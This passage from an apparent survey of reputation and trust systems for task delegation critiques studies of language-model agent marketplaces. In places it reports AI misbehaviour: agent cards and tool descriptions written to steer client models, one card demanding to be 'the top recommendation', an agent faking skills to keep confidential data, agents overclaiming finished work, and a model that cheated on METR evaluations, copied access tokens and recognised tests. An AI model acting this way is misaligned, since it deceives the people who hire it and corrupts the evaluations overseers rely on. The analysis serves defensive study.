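In *DRF*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a reputation threshold with language-model agents. In each round, every agent bids a cost, and the client drops agents whose reputation is below the threshold. It ranks the others by a score that combines reputation, cost and a bonus for agents it has seldom chosen. Agents then rate each other's solutions, and ratings from agents with a high reputation count for more. An agent gains reputation if its combined rating is high enough and otherwise loses some.

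Lou and colleagues report better results and greater efficiency on reasoning and programming tasks. However, their formula for the penalty does not do what they intend. They say that worse work should cost an agent more reputation, but the formula is

new reputation = old reputation − rating × old reputation × β

where β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.5 and the agent's reputation is 0.8, a failing rating of 0.5 lowers it to 0.6, while a much worse rating of 0.1 lowers it only to 0.76. A rating of zero costs the agent nothing. Replacing the rating with 1 minus the rating would fix this.

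### Newcomers who never get a first job

A client that always hires the most trusted bidder gives newcomers no chance to build a record. Under the beta estimate, a roofer without a record starts at a trust estimate of 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 excludes him, and because he gets no work, his estimate stays at 0.5. Bad luck can also shut out good contractors. A roofer who succeeds 90% of the time has a one-in-ten chance of failing his first job, and that failure would lower his estimate to 0.33.

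Kravari and colleagues acknowledge that agents with a low reputation sometimes can't win tasks in their system. The bonus in DRF doesn't solve this, because the client applies the threshold before the bonus. An agent that drops below the threshold gets no more work with which to rebuild its reputation.

The usual remedy is exploration, which means giving some jobs to contractors that don't currently look best, to learn about them. The simplest method is to pick a bidder at random for, say, one job in ten. If there are 20 bidders, then out of every 200 jobs, each gets about one through exploration.

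A client can lose a lot by trying new contractors. Suppose the landlord has a roofer who succeeds 80% of the time, and a newcomer charges the same and is equally likely to have any success rate from 0 to 100%. The newcomer has a one in five chance of being better than her current roofer, and would then be better by 10 percentage points on average. Even if ten trial jobs showed her exactly how good the newcomer was, she would lose about three dry roofs during the trial and gain an average of only 0.02 per later job, so she would need 150 later jobs to break even. She would lose fewer roofs if she dropped a newcomer who failed early. If clients share their records, the others can learn from her trial without taking the same risk, so each client has a reason to wait for someone else to try the newcomer.

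A better method directs exploration towards contractors about whom the client knows least. A common version, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each contractor's success rate:

score = success rate + √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of jobs the client has awarded and *n* is the number that went to this contractor. After 12 jobs, a roofer with eight successes in ten scores 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50. One with a single success in two jobs scores 0.50 + 1.58 = 2.08 and gets the next job. His bonus shrinks as he gets more work, so he has to do well to stay ahead.

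The client can also explore more when contractors seem to be changing. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that keeps two trust values for each contractor, one that changes slowly and one that changes quickly. The client explores when the two values differ, and always hires the contractor with the best reputation when they agree for every contractor.

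Newcomers can also win work by charging less, but only on small jobs. To match Bell's expected gain of 50 on the repair worth 100, a roofer with a trust estimate of 0.5 would have to work for nothing. On the repair worth 60, he beats Ames with any bid below 14. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly proposes that low-trust contractors start with a cap on task value and mandatory oversight. It also warns that contractors can inflate their records by choosing easy tasks, so a roofer's success on sheds should not count fully towards his trust estimate for houses.

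### Trusted contractors with too much work

The most trusted contractor can also suffer from this award rule, because every client tries to hire it. Yu and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients and 200 contractors. Half the contractors did correct work 90% of the time, and the other half 10%. Each could handle ten requests per time step, and clients counted a result as a failure if it took more than three steps. Clients chose at random 15% of the time and otherwise picked the contractor with the best reputation they knew of.

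As a good contractor's reputation rose, more clients chose it, until it had too much work to meet its deadlines. Complaints then lowered its reputation until clients went elsewhere, and the cycle began again. Yu and colleagues call this the reputation damage problem. The good contractors did correct work 90% of the time, but their reputations averaged about 0.53.

The delays arose because too many clients chose the same few contractors at once. The 100 good contractors could together handle 1,000 requests per step, as many as the clients made.

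In a variant, contractors dropped requests that had passed their deadline and told the clients. Their average reputation fell further, to 0.43, because clients learned of the failures sooner and complained sooner.

A contract net offers some protection against overload because a busy contractor can decline to bid. But a contractor with several outstanding bids can still win too many tasks, as in Smith's CNET, and one that bids on everything will have the same problem as the contractors in the simulation.

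Yu and colleagues describe three remedies. Under Global Considerations, clients choose contractors at random, weighted by reputation, and an overloaded contractor's weight shrinks in proportion to its overload. A contractor that can handle 10 requests but receives 40 has a quarter of its usual weight. With SWORD, a central broker spreads the work, but it becomes a bottleneck in large systems and clients cannot see how it decides. With DRAFT, each contractor decides which requests to accept.

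Yu, Miao and colleagues (2014), in *Reputation-aware Task Allocation for Human Trustees*, developed a rule of the last kind for human contractors, on the assumption that each extra bit of income adds less to a person's well-being. The number of new tasks to accept is

Ψ / *q* − 1 / (*rR*), rounded down

where *q* is the number of tasks already waiting, *r* the contractor's reputation, *R* the pay per task and Ψ a number that expresses how eager the contractor is to work. The result cannot be less than zero or more than the contractor's capacity. With Ψ = 20, *r* = 0.9 and *R* = 1, a contractor with four tasks waiting accepts three more, and one with ten waiting accepts none. If nothing is waiting, it accepts as many as it can handle.

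If all contractors follow the rule, a higher Ψ brings their total well-being closer to the best possible, but clients may wait longer. Yu and colleagues based their simulations on how 122 students divided tasks during an eight-week software project. They report that the rule did significantly better than five alternatives, especially when the workload was heavy.

### Language-model agents that decide whether to outsource

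*COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these elements in a system for language-model agents. The client splits a task into subtasks and decides for each one whether to do it itself or hire another agent.

It first drops contractors whose skills match the subtask by less than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then compares the others on cost, reliability, speed and security, using a method called TOPSIS. The method constructs an imaginary best contractor from the best value on each criterion and an imaginary worst one from the worst values. A real contractor's score is

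distance from the worst / (distance from the best + distance from the worst)

The client outsources the subtask if it is at least 80% confident in the decision and the top score is above 0.6. In one decision out of ten, it explores by hiring a contractor at random, without applying the skill threshold.

The score only compares contractors with each other. If two terrible contractors bid and one is slightly better on every criterion, that one gets a perfect score of 1. The client also calculates its own cost of doing the subtask, but the final test in the published algorithm doesn't compare this cost with the contractor's.

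In 239 simulated runs by Bhatt and colleagues, outsourcing reduced costs by 41.8% on average. The savings fell from 70.9% with 5 clients to 35.4% with 50. They acknowledge that the simulation assumes honest and perfectly reliable contractors. Some of the savings in their text differ from those in their table. For one-day simulations, the text gives 0% and the table gives 27.1%.

They then ran the system on 240 tasks, such as analysing financial documents, with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as contractors. They report savings of 20.3% with exploration and 1.9% without it, and conclude that exploration is essential because it lets clients discover good contractors.

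The prices Bhatt and colleagues give do not support this conclusion. Doing a task locally cost $0.00002, so doing all 240 locally would cost about half a cent, while contractors charged between $0.80 and $2.00 per task. They also report savings of up to 344.4% on individual tasks, although a client cannot save more than 100% of a cost. They do not explain how outsourcing at these prices could save money.

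The client outsourced 11.4% of the tasks, the same as the exploration rate, so apparently every outsourced task was a random choice and the decision rule itself never chose a contractor. Bhatt and colleagues say it was reasonable for the rule to favor local work at these prices, and they call the dependence on exploration a design flaw. The run without exploration covered only 35 tasks of two types, compared with 240 tasks of four types in the other run, so the difference in savings may have other causes. Every task in both runs succeeded, so there were no unreliable contractors for exploration to reveal.

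## Contractors that overstate their ability in bids

Clients in Griffiths's model rank contractors partly by the quality they advertise, and clients in DRAMa take each bidder's reputation from its own bid. A contractor can inflate either figure without penalty.

Suppose the landlord has no records of her own, and four roofers each tell her how often their repairs succeed:

| Roofer | True success rate | Claimed success rate |
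|---|---|---|
| Dunn | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Eady | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ford | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gray | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The client chooses the bidder who claims the most ability, so she hires Gray, whose actual success rate is 0.5. Choosing at random would have given her an average success rate of 0.725. If Gray had told the truth, she would have hired Dunn under the same rule.

Each claim is a true rate plus an exaggeration, so a client that picks the highest claim selects for both. If the roofers differ more in how much they exaggerate than in how well they work, she mostly selects for exaggeration. Adding honest bidders doesn't protect her. If fifty more roofers truthfully claim 0.90 or less, she still hires Gray, whereas a random draw would almost never pick him.

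The rule isn't always this bad. If all four roofers added 0.05 to their true rates, their order would stay the same and she would hire Dunn. If all four claimed 1.0, she couldn't tell them apart by their claims and would have to draw lots. She does worse than chance only when some bidders exaggerate more than others and the winner is worse than the average bidder. This is plausible because a poor roofer who tells the truth never wins under this rule. But it may not last, because Dunn has reason to start exaggerating once he has lost enough jobs to Gray.

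### The provenance paradox

Sunil Prakash tested the rule on language-model agents in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, published in March 2026. Provenance here means information about where a result or claim comes from. The paradox is that a client can do worse with information about quality than without it.

The simulation has ten contractors with true qualities between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven report their quality to within 0.02. The other three add between 0.35 and 0.45, which makes their claims the highest in the pool. The quality of each piece of work is the contractor's true quality plus a small random error. Prakash ran 100 tasks under each of three rules:

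| How the client chooses | Mean quality | Chose the best contractor | Chose an inflating contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 6% | 25% |
| Highest self-report | 0.55 | 0% | 100% |
| Highest attested quality | 0.95 | 100% | 0% |

The test's design ensured that attested quality would succeed, because the program gave the client each contractor's true quality instead of a third party's findings. The score of 0.95 is therefore the result with perfect information, and a real certificate could be wrong or out of date. The design also ensured that self-reports would fail, because Prakash chose the exaggerations so that an inflating contractor would always come first. The simulation repeats the arithmetic of the four-roofer example with more bidders.

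Prakash also reports an effect size of 9.51 for attested choice over random choice. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, and the paper's averages and spreads give only about 2.2 for this comparison. The same calculation gives about 10 for attested choice against self-reports, so the comparison is probably mislabelled.

More informative is a second set of simulations, in which Prakash varied three things:

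- the share of contractors that inflate (10%, 30%, 50% or 70%)
- the size of the exaggeration (0.10 to 0.15, 0.25 to 0.35, or 0.40 to 0.50)
- the number of contractors (5, 10 or 20)

Choosing by self-report was worse than choosing at random in 10 of the 36 combinations. These 10 were concentrated among the combinations where at least 30% of the contractors inflated their ability and the exaggeration was medium or high. Half of the 36 combinations meet both conditions, so self-reports often beat chance even there. A single liar misleads the client only if his claim exceeds every honest one. A roofer with a true rate of 0.5 who adds 0.3 claims 0.8 and still loses to Dunn. With many liars and large exaggerations, a bad contractor is more likely to make the highest claim.

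The paper's abstract states that the paradox "emerges reliably when dishonest delegates are present", a stronger claim than 10 cases in 36 support. The body more cautiously calls it "real but not universal". Self-reports did not match attested quality in any combination, but this was almost guaranteed because the paper used true quality in place of attestation.

#### The test with real models

Prakash then used three contractors built on Anthropic's Claude models. The claimed quality was 0.85 for Claude Sonnet, 0.80 for Claude Haiku, and 0.95 for a second copy of Haiku instructed to answer in one or two sentences. Each rule assigned ten reasoning tasks, and Sonnet graded the answers from 1 to 10.

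Choosing by self-report always picked the restricted Haiku and scored 8.90. Attested choice always picked Sonnet and scored 9.30, the same as random choice.

The drop from 9.30 to 8.90 is in the direction Prakash predicted, but it is only four points in total over ten tasks, and the paper gives no significance test. The result for attested choice is harder to explain, because Sonnet didn't beat a random mix that included the restricted Haiku, even though Sonnet graded its own answers, which should if anything have helped it. If the random rule used each model equally often and each model's average stayed the same across rules, the ordinary Haiku must have averaged 9.7, more than Sonnet. With ten tasks, this could easily be noise. The tasks may also have been too easy to separate the models, since all three averages are close to the maximum.

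Prakash's earlier paper on the same protocol, *LDP* (2026), has a similar gap. It describes the LLM Delegate Protocol, a set of messages that language-model agents use to pass tasks to each other. In one experiment, contractors attached confidence scores to their work before another step combined it. Unreliable scores made the combined result worse, while accurate scores brought no significant improvement (p = 0.47, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time). Prakash concludes that such information is valuable only if someone verifies it, but the experiment is better evidence that unverified scores do harm than that verified scores help.

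### Who vouches for a skill on an agent card

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different organisations find each other and delegate tasks. Google released it in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation took over its governance that June. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes what it can do and how to reach it. The agent writes its card before anyone has announced a task, so the card is closer to the messages that idle nodes in Smith's network sent to advertise themselves than to a bid. But clients use it much as they would a bid. According to the A2A Project's *Agent discovery*, part of the standard's documentation, a client agent reads the card to determine whether the other agent suits its task.

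Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1 of the standard, calls the card "self-describing". Each listed skill must have an identifier, a name, a description and some keywords. It can also have example requests, input and output formats, and security requirements. There is no field for a test result, a record of past work, or the name of anyone who has checked the skill, so only the agent that lists a skill vouches for it.

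A card may also carry an optional digital signature. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, explains that the signature protects the card against tampering, but that the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A2ABreak* that a signature confirms who published the card, but not whether the skills on it are real.

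Ghumare also notes that A2A has no standard registry of agents and gives skills no formal meaning, so a developer either writes rules for matching tasks to agents or has a language model read the descriptions and decide.

Lotfi and colleagues modelled the standard as 37 states and 76 transitions, and found 11 weaknesses that an agent could exploit while following every rule, including the optional ones. In one, an agent falsely advertises on its card a skill in a sensitive field. A client reads the card, hires the agent and sends it confidential data. The agent keeps the data and returns an invented result, and the protocol registers no error.

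Gray wanted to be paid for roofing, so the landlord could have protected herself somewhat by paying only for a dry roof. Paying only for success protects a client much less against an agent that wants the data, because the agent gets the data as soon as the client sends the task.

### Descriptions written to win

A language model that reads descriptions can also respond to their wording. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested this on tools, which are programs that a model can call. They gave a model a request and two tools that worked identically, and edited the description of one. They ran each case in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first tool listed.

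One added sentence described the tool as "the most effective function for this purpose" and instructed the model to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the figures were 66.9% and 8.5%. Combining several edits raised the ratio of correct uses of the edited tool to those of the original to more than eleven to one for both models.

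Other edits affected the two models differently. Adding that Google had developed the tool increased GPT-4.1's use of it by 43% but did not change Qwen2.5-7B's. Claims about how many users the tool had showed a similar pattern but had a smaller effect.

Because the two tools were identical, choosing the one with the boastful description did no harm, and the models had no other basis for choosing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a boast would outweigh a better tool or a good record. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. Still, an agent card has the same weakness as these descriptions, because its author can write anything in it.

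Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, cite an experiment by Deshmukh and others in which manipulated cards redirected client agents to an attacker's address. Names matter as well as descriptions. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, found that swapping the labels for helpers' model families nearly tripled how often a lead agent obtained the one risky helper's response. Hiding these labels was the most consistent of the three defences they tested.

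Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million internet domains to see how common manipulation is, and found 310 valid agent cards. Two people read every card and, after discussing ten disagreements, judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein, with claims of "94.7% accuracy" and the widest protocol support in the industry. The card also contained the statement that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for anyone recommending such agents.

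The readers found only one malicious card in 310, but they judged the text without testing the agents. A card that simply listed a skill its agent lacked would have looked harmless to them.

Automatic screening has the same limit. It can remove a card that tries to give the client orders, but it cannot show the landlord that Gray's true rate is 0.50. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had nine language models judge the 310 cards. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 that the readers distrusted, along with 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 129 harmless cards, so a client that relied on it would turn away nearly half of the acceptable contractors. On 260 invented cards with a range of attacks, the share that the models caught varied from 25.8% to 92.3%.

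### What it costs to check a claim

Somebody has to look at Gray's work to find that out. Prakash proposes labelling each quality claim with its source: the contractor itself, results observed while the system was running, a trusted third party, or an external benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The label should also give the kind of task and the date of the check, since ability varies by task and updates change models. Prakash says a client is immune to the paradox if it accepts only third-party or benchmark claims, but that holds only if those claims are accurate. Prakash also acknowledges that the paper provides no system for issuing them.

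Observed results are the hardest to fake, provided the client observes them itself. (Agents also overstate finished work. The tests in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) include incomplete reviews with misleading reports, a problem for the next section.) They also catch large exaggerations quickly. Suppose the landlord gives each new roofer who claims 0.95 up to five jobs, and drops him at the second failure:

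| True success rate | Chance that she drops him |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2% |
| 0.85 | 16% |
| 0.55 | 74% |

The landlord catches most of the roofers who exaggerate by 0.40, as the inflating contractors in the simulation did, and rarely drops an honest one. She misses most of those who exaggerate by 0.10, but they do her less harm. She gets up to two leaking roofs for every bad roofer she tries, and so does every other landlord in town unless they share their results.

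A trial task can be cheaper than a real job. A client that needs figures extracted from financial reports can first send a report it has already processed and compare the answers. The client still has to pay for the trial and prepare a task with a known answer. Performance on a small task is also weak evidence of performance on a large one, and after a few uses the answer may spread among contractors. If the contractor can tell that the task is a trial, it can work harder than it will on later jobs.

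Third-party attestation lets many clients share the cost of one inspection. A surveyor who inspects twenty of Gray's roofs charges once, and every landlord can use the result. Lotfi and colleagues propose adding this to A2A as a signed statement that ties a skill to a particular agent and key for a limited period. The client would keep its own list of trusted attesters, because an agent allowed to supply the attester's key could invent the attester. The client would have to check for a valid statement before handing over a sensitive task.

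Lotfi and colleagues used a formal model to confirm that the present rules allow a client to delegate to an agent that claims a skill it lacks, and that the added check prevents this. The model assumes that attesters are right. If contractors choose and pay their own attesters, a lenient one will attract more business. Even an accurate statement covers only what the agent could do when the attester tested it, and Lotfi and colleagues note that it would not guarantee the agent's behaviour during the task.

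External benchmarks have the further advantage that every contractor does the same tasks, so a client can compare the scores directly. But once a score brings in work, a contractor has reason to raise the score by any means available, including some that have nothing to do with the work. (A different approach is to pay contractors in a way that makes honest reports worthwhile, which a later section covers.)

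### When the test itself misleads

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that copied access tokens to restart a stalled job (METR, 2026). METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model software tasks and records how long each would take a skilled person. The tasks take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

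The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

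The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with these attempts:

| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. It is nearly seven working weeks, far longer than any task in the test. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, so it is not a neutral compromise. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of what the model can do.

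Which figure a client should use depends on what it wants to know. To estimate how far it can trust a contractor, it can reasonably count cheating as failure, because a contractor that copies the answer has not done the task. This assumes that the contractor would cheat about as often on the client's own work, which is uncertain because METR believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. As an estimate of ability, 11.3 hours may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly.

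METR also saw the model reason about the test environment and show considerable awareness of its situation. Trial tasks have the same difficulty, since a contractor that can recognise a test can behave differently in it.

After its own measurement failed, METR, an outside evaluator, concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared.

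OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, because METR had worked under a confidentiality agreement. METR says there was an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions as a result. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A client that relies on an attested claim would want to know about such terms, but a signed statement that lists only the skill, the agent, the key and the expiry date would not include them.

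## False reports about past work

A client that distrusts bids and certificates can judge contractors by their records of finished jobs. Gray, the roofer who claimed a success rate of 0.95, succeeds half the time, and the landlord could have roughly estimated this by watching ten of his roofs through a winter. But records can also be false, because the contractor may report unfinished work as done, the client may misjudge the result, or other agents may lie about it.

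### Failures that go down as successes

Suppose a client records every *inform-done* message, FIPA's bare notice that a job is finished, as a success. Gray fails five of ten jobs but sends *inform-done* for all ten, so the client records ten successes and gives Gray a trust estimate of 0.92. Dunn succeeds at nine jobs and admits that the tenth went wrong. Dunn's estimate is only 0.83, so the client hires Gray.

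Language-model agents file such reports too, as with the incomplete reviews in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*.

A client that inspects the work can still get it wrong. Suppose the landlord looks at each roof a week after the repair and notices only 60% of the failures. Gray's recorded success rate is then

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70

and Dunn's is 0.94 instead of 0.90. More jobs don't correct this. After a thousand repairs she would be almost certain that Gray succeeds 70% of the time. The errors also favour the worse contractor, because he has more failures for her to miss, and they shrink the gap between the two roofers from 40 percentage points to 24.

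The problem is worse if the contractor knows what the client checks. In METR's test, GPT-5.6 Sol took the expected answer from hidden source code, and a client that compared only the answers would have recorded a success. The remedy is better checks, which the section on monitoring covers. The rest of this section is about lies by other agents, and about contractors that earn a good record in order to exploit it.

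### Attacks on a reputation

If a client adds up everyone's reports and applies the beta estimate, Gray's 4 successes and 6 failures give him an estimate of 5/12, or 0.42.

#### Praise and complaints

Gray asks some friends to report 20 successful repairs that never happened. His estimate becomes

(24 + 1) / (30 + 2) = 0.78

Researchers use the term "ballot stuffing" for giving unfairly high ratings. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Robustness of Trust Models and Combinations for Handling Unfair Ratings*, mention a real case in which three men gave each other good ratings several times and later sold a fake painting for a very high price.

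The friends can also make false complaints about a rival, which is known as bad-mouthing. Dunn has 18 successes and 2 failures, for an estimate of 0.86. Twenty invented failures lower it to 0.45.

Gray can overtake Dunn with fewer false reports if he mixes the two kinds. He would need 40 false successes for himself or 24 false failures for Dunn, but 8 of each, 16 in total, are also enough. If there are many good roofers in town, though, false successes are more useful, since they lift Gray above all of them and a false failure hurts only one.

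Because of the error in DRF's penalty formula, a rival would do more harm with a rating just below the pass mark than with a zero.

#### Fake and discarded identities

Gray doesn't need friends if he can open 20 accounts himself, which is called a Sybil attack. Jøsang and Ismail's discount ignores reports from accounts with no ratings, but Gray can get around this by having his accounts rate each other. If each one gives the other 19 a good rating and then reports one successful repair by Gray, their 20 reports count as 17.3 successes, and his estimate rises to 0.76, two hundredths lower than it would be without the discount.

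A roofer could also abandon his name and take a new one. Under the beta estimate, a roofer with no record has an estimate of 0.50, so anyone with more failures than successes gains by starting again. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such, 2013) notes that researchers use several names for this problem, including "whitewashing". Witnesses can also change their names once clients have learned to ignore them.

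#### Small jobs first, then a large one

The last attack needs no false reports. A roofer does 20 small repairs honestly, and his estimate reaches 21/22, or 0.95. Then he takes full payment for a large roof and never turns up. The estimate drops to 21/23, or 0.91, which is still higher than Dunn's.

After 21 more honest small jobs, the contractor is back at exactly 0.95 and can cheat again. Forgetting old results hardly changes this. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the fraud lowers the estimate from 0.91 to 0.82, but 22 honest jobs restore it.

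Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that, against four kinds of trust model, including probabilistic ones, an agent can always find a cycle of good and bad conduct to repeat indefinitely. They also proved that no single cycle works forever against a model called AER, and that the number of good acts needed to reach a given level of trust grows with each cycle.

### Removing ratings far from the majority

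Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska (2004) added a filter to the beta system that throws out witnesses who disagree with the rest. It works like this:

1. Start with all the witnesses and compute the contractor's overall estimate from their combined reports.
2. For each witness, draw the beta curve that his own reports would give.
3. If the overall estimate lies in the extreme tail of that curve, say the lowest or highest 1%, drop the witness.
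4. Recompute the overall estimate from those who remain, and repeat until nobody else drops out.

Suppose ten clients have each given Dunn ten jobs and now report on his work. The honest clients each report nine successes and one failure, while the liars each report ten failures.

| Liars among the ten | Estimate without the filter | Whom the filter drops | Estimate with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
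| 3 | 0.63 | The liars | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.45 | Everyone | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.27 | The honest clients | 0.01 |

The filter repairs almost all the damage caused by three liars, but with seven it makes the damage complete. When liars and honest reporters are equal in number, the overall estimate is so far from both groups' reports that the filter drops them all, leaving the client with no information.

The same thing happened when Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen, in *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, simulated a market of six sellers and 90 buyers, with between 20% and 80% of the buyers lying. When half of the buyers lied, the filter was about as good as chance at telling who was honest, and over 120 days it came to label nearly every buyer a liar. When most of them lied, it did much worse than chance.

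The filter can also fail against a minority of liars, because a client with a long record has a narrower curve than one with a short record. Suppose false complaints have lowered a perfect roofer's overall estimate to 0.88. A client who has truthfully reported 50 successes has only 1% of his curve below 0.91, so the filter drops him. An account whose only report is a complaint has such a wide curve that the filter keeps it as long as the overall estimate is below 0.90. An attacker who uses a new account for every lie can therefore stay in the estimate after the filter has dropped honest regular clients.

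The filter can also drop buyers with short records when nobody lies. Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen describe a seller with 500 good ratings and no bad ones. The filter drops buyers who contributed only one, two or three of those ratings, because their curves give failure slightly too high a probability.

### Weighting witnesses by their past accuracy

A landlord might prefer to ask how a neighbour's earlier advice turned out. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, built a trust model on this idea. The client relies on its own experience when it has enough, meaning that the true success rate is probably within a chosen margin of its estimate. Otherwise it asks witnesses, and treats each report as follows:

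1. Turn the report into an estimate and note which band it falls in, for example 0.8 to 1.
2. Look up the earlier occasions on which this witness gave an opinion in that band and the client then dealt with the contractor. Count how many of those jobs succeeded.
3. Draw the beta curve for that count. The share of the curve inside the band is the probability that the witness is accurate.
4. Pull the report towards "no information" by an amount that depends on this probability. Both the estimate and its spread move, so an unreliable report becomes less extreme and also counts as fewer jobs.
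5. Add up the adjusted reports together with the client's own results.

For example, a neighbour reports that Ford has had 18 successes and 2 failures, which gives an estimate of 0.86. The neighbour has recommended ten roofers this strongly before, and nine of them did the job well. With five equal bands, the probability that his report is accurate is 0.68, and the 20 jobs he reported count as 5.3 successes and 1.1 failures. If only three of the ten roofers had done well, the probability would be about 0.0002 and his report would count for almost nothing.

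The adjustment shrinks large claims most, so a liar can't gain much by reporting thousands of jobs. It also discounts a neighbour's reports when they are honest but misleading, for example because roofers take more trouble over his house than over hers, so she doesn't need to know whether he lied.

A stranger has given no earlier opinions, so his curve is flat and his accuracy is 0.2, the width of one band. Under this method, Gray's 20 new accounts, each reporting one false success, would raise Gray's score from 0.42 to 0.53 instead of to 0.78.

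Teacy and colleagues tested the model on 101 simulated contractors with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. The client had 20 witnesses, and a liar reported the reverse of the truth, turning 0.9 into 0.1. They compared it with the majority filter and with a client that assumes 0.5 for everyone:

- With no liars or with half the witnesses lying, both methods beat the client that assumes 0.5. TRAVOS had errors at most as large as the filter's and improved as it learned about its witnesses.
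- When every witness lied, both did worse than assuming 0.5, although TRAVOS suffered less.
- In a separate test with half the witnesses lying, a client that had dealt with each witness only ten times did worse for a while by listening to them than by using its own experience alone. With 20 dealings the problem disappeared.

The method assumes that contractors don't change, as Teacy and colleagues say. If a roofer works well until June and then starts cheating, a neighbour who praised him honestly in May now has a record of praise followed by failures. In the market of Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen, when sellers behaved well first and badly later, the method could tell honest buyers from liars little better than chance. With 30% of buyers lying, it also did much worse than the majority filter for the first ten days, because clients had too little experience to judge anyone's advice.

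### Using both defences together

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues put these methods through six attacks. In their simulated market, two large sellers, one honest and one dishonest, compete for half of all purchases. Of the 20 buyers, 6 lie in the milder attacks and 14 in the others. A score of 1 means that honest buyers always choose the honest one of the two large sellers, and −1 that they always choose the dishonest one. (Chance can push a score slightly past either end.)

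The "personalised" model in the table compares a witness's ratings with the client's where both have rated the same sellers, and with the majority's where they haven't.

| Attack | Majority filter | TRAVOS | Personalised | TRAVOS, then filter | Personalised, then filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority always lies | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Minority is honest at first, then lies | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
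| Minority lies under a new name each day | −0.48 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Majority always lies | −0.98 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Majority is honest at first, then lies | −0.63 | −0.60 | 0.67 | −0.57 | 0.87 |
| Majority lies under new names each day | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

No single model survived all six attacks. TRAVOS went from nearly perfect to completely wrong when the liars who changed names became the majority, and the reason is that it discounts strangers too gently. Suppose it gives each of 14 liars a weight of 0.4 and each of 6 honest buyers a weight of 0.6, and everyone rates an honest seller once. The seller's estimate is

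(0.6 × 6 + 1) / (0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 6 + 2) = 0.41

so a large number of slightly distrusted liars outvotes a few slightly trusted honest buyers.

The combined methods drop every witness whose weight is below 0.5 before applying the majority filter. In this example, that removes all 14 liars. If the majority filter is applied first, it may remove the honest buyers, and no later step can restore them.

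The combination of TRAVOS and the filter still fails when a majority builds up trust before lying. Those liars end up with weights slightly above the 0.5 cut-off, so they pass the first test. An attacker who knew about the cut-off would aim to stay just above it. The personalised combination withstood all six attacks, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues designed the combinations after seeing how the single models failed against those same attacks. Their evaluation also left out cheating strategies by sellers, which they planned to add later.

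### When every witness tells the truth

Reputation systems can fail even when no rating is false. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) simulated a market where all buyers report honestly and receive every other buyer's reports, but sellers cheat in more deliberate ways than in earlier tests.

The market has 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers are honest, a third cheat at random half the time, and a third use the attack under test. All sellers charge the same price for the same product, and a buyer learns only after 14 days whether a purchase was honest. An honest seller keeps 25% of the price as profit. A seller that ships nothing keeps the full price, so it needs only a quarter of an honest seller's sales to earn as much.

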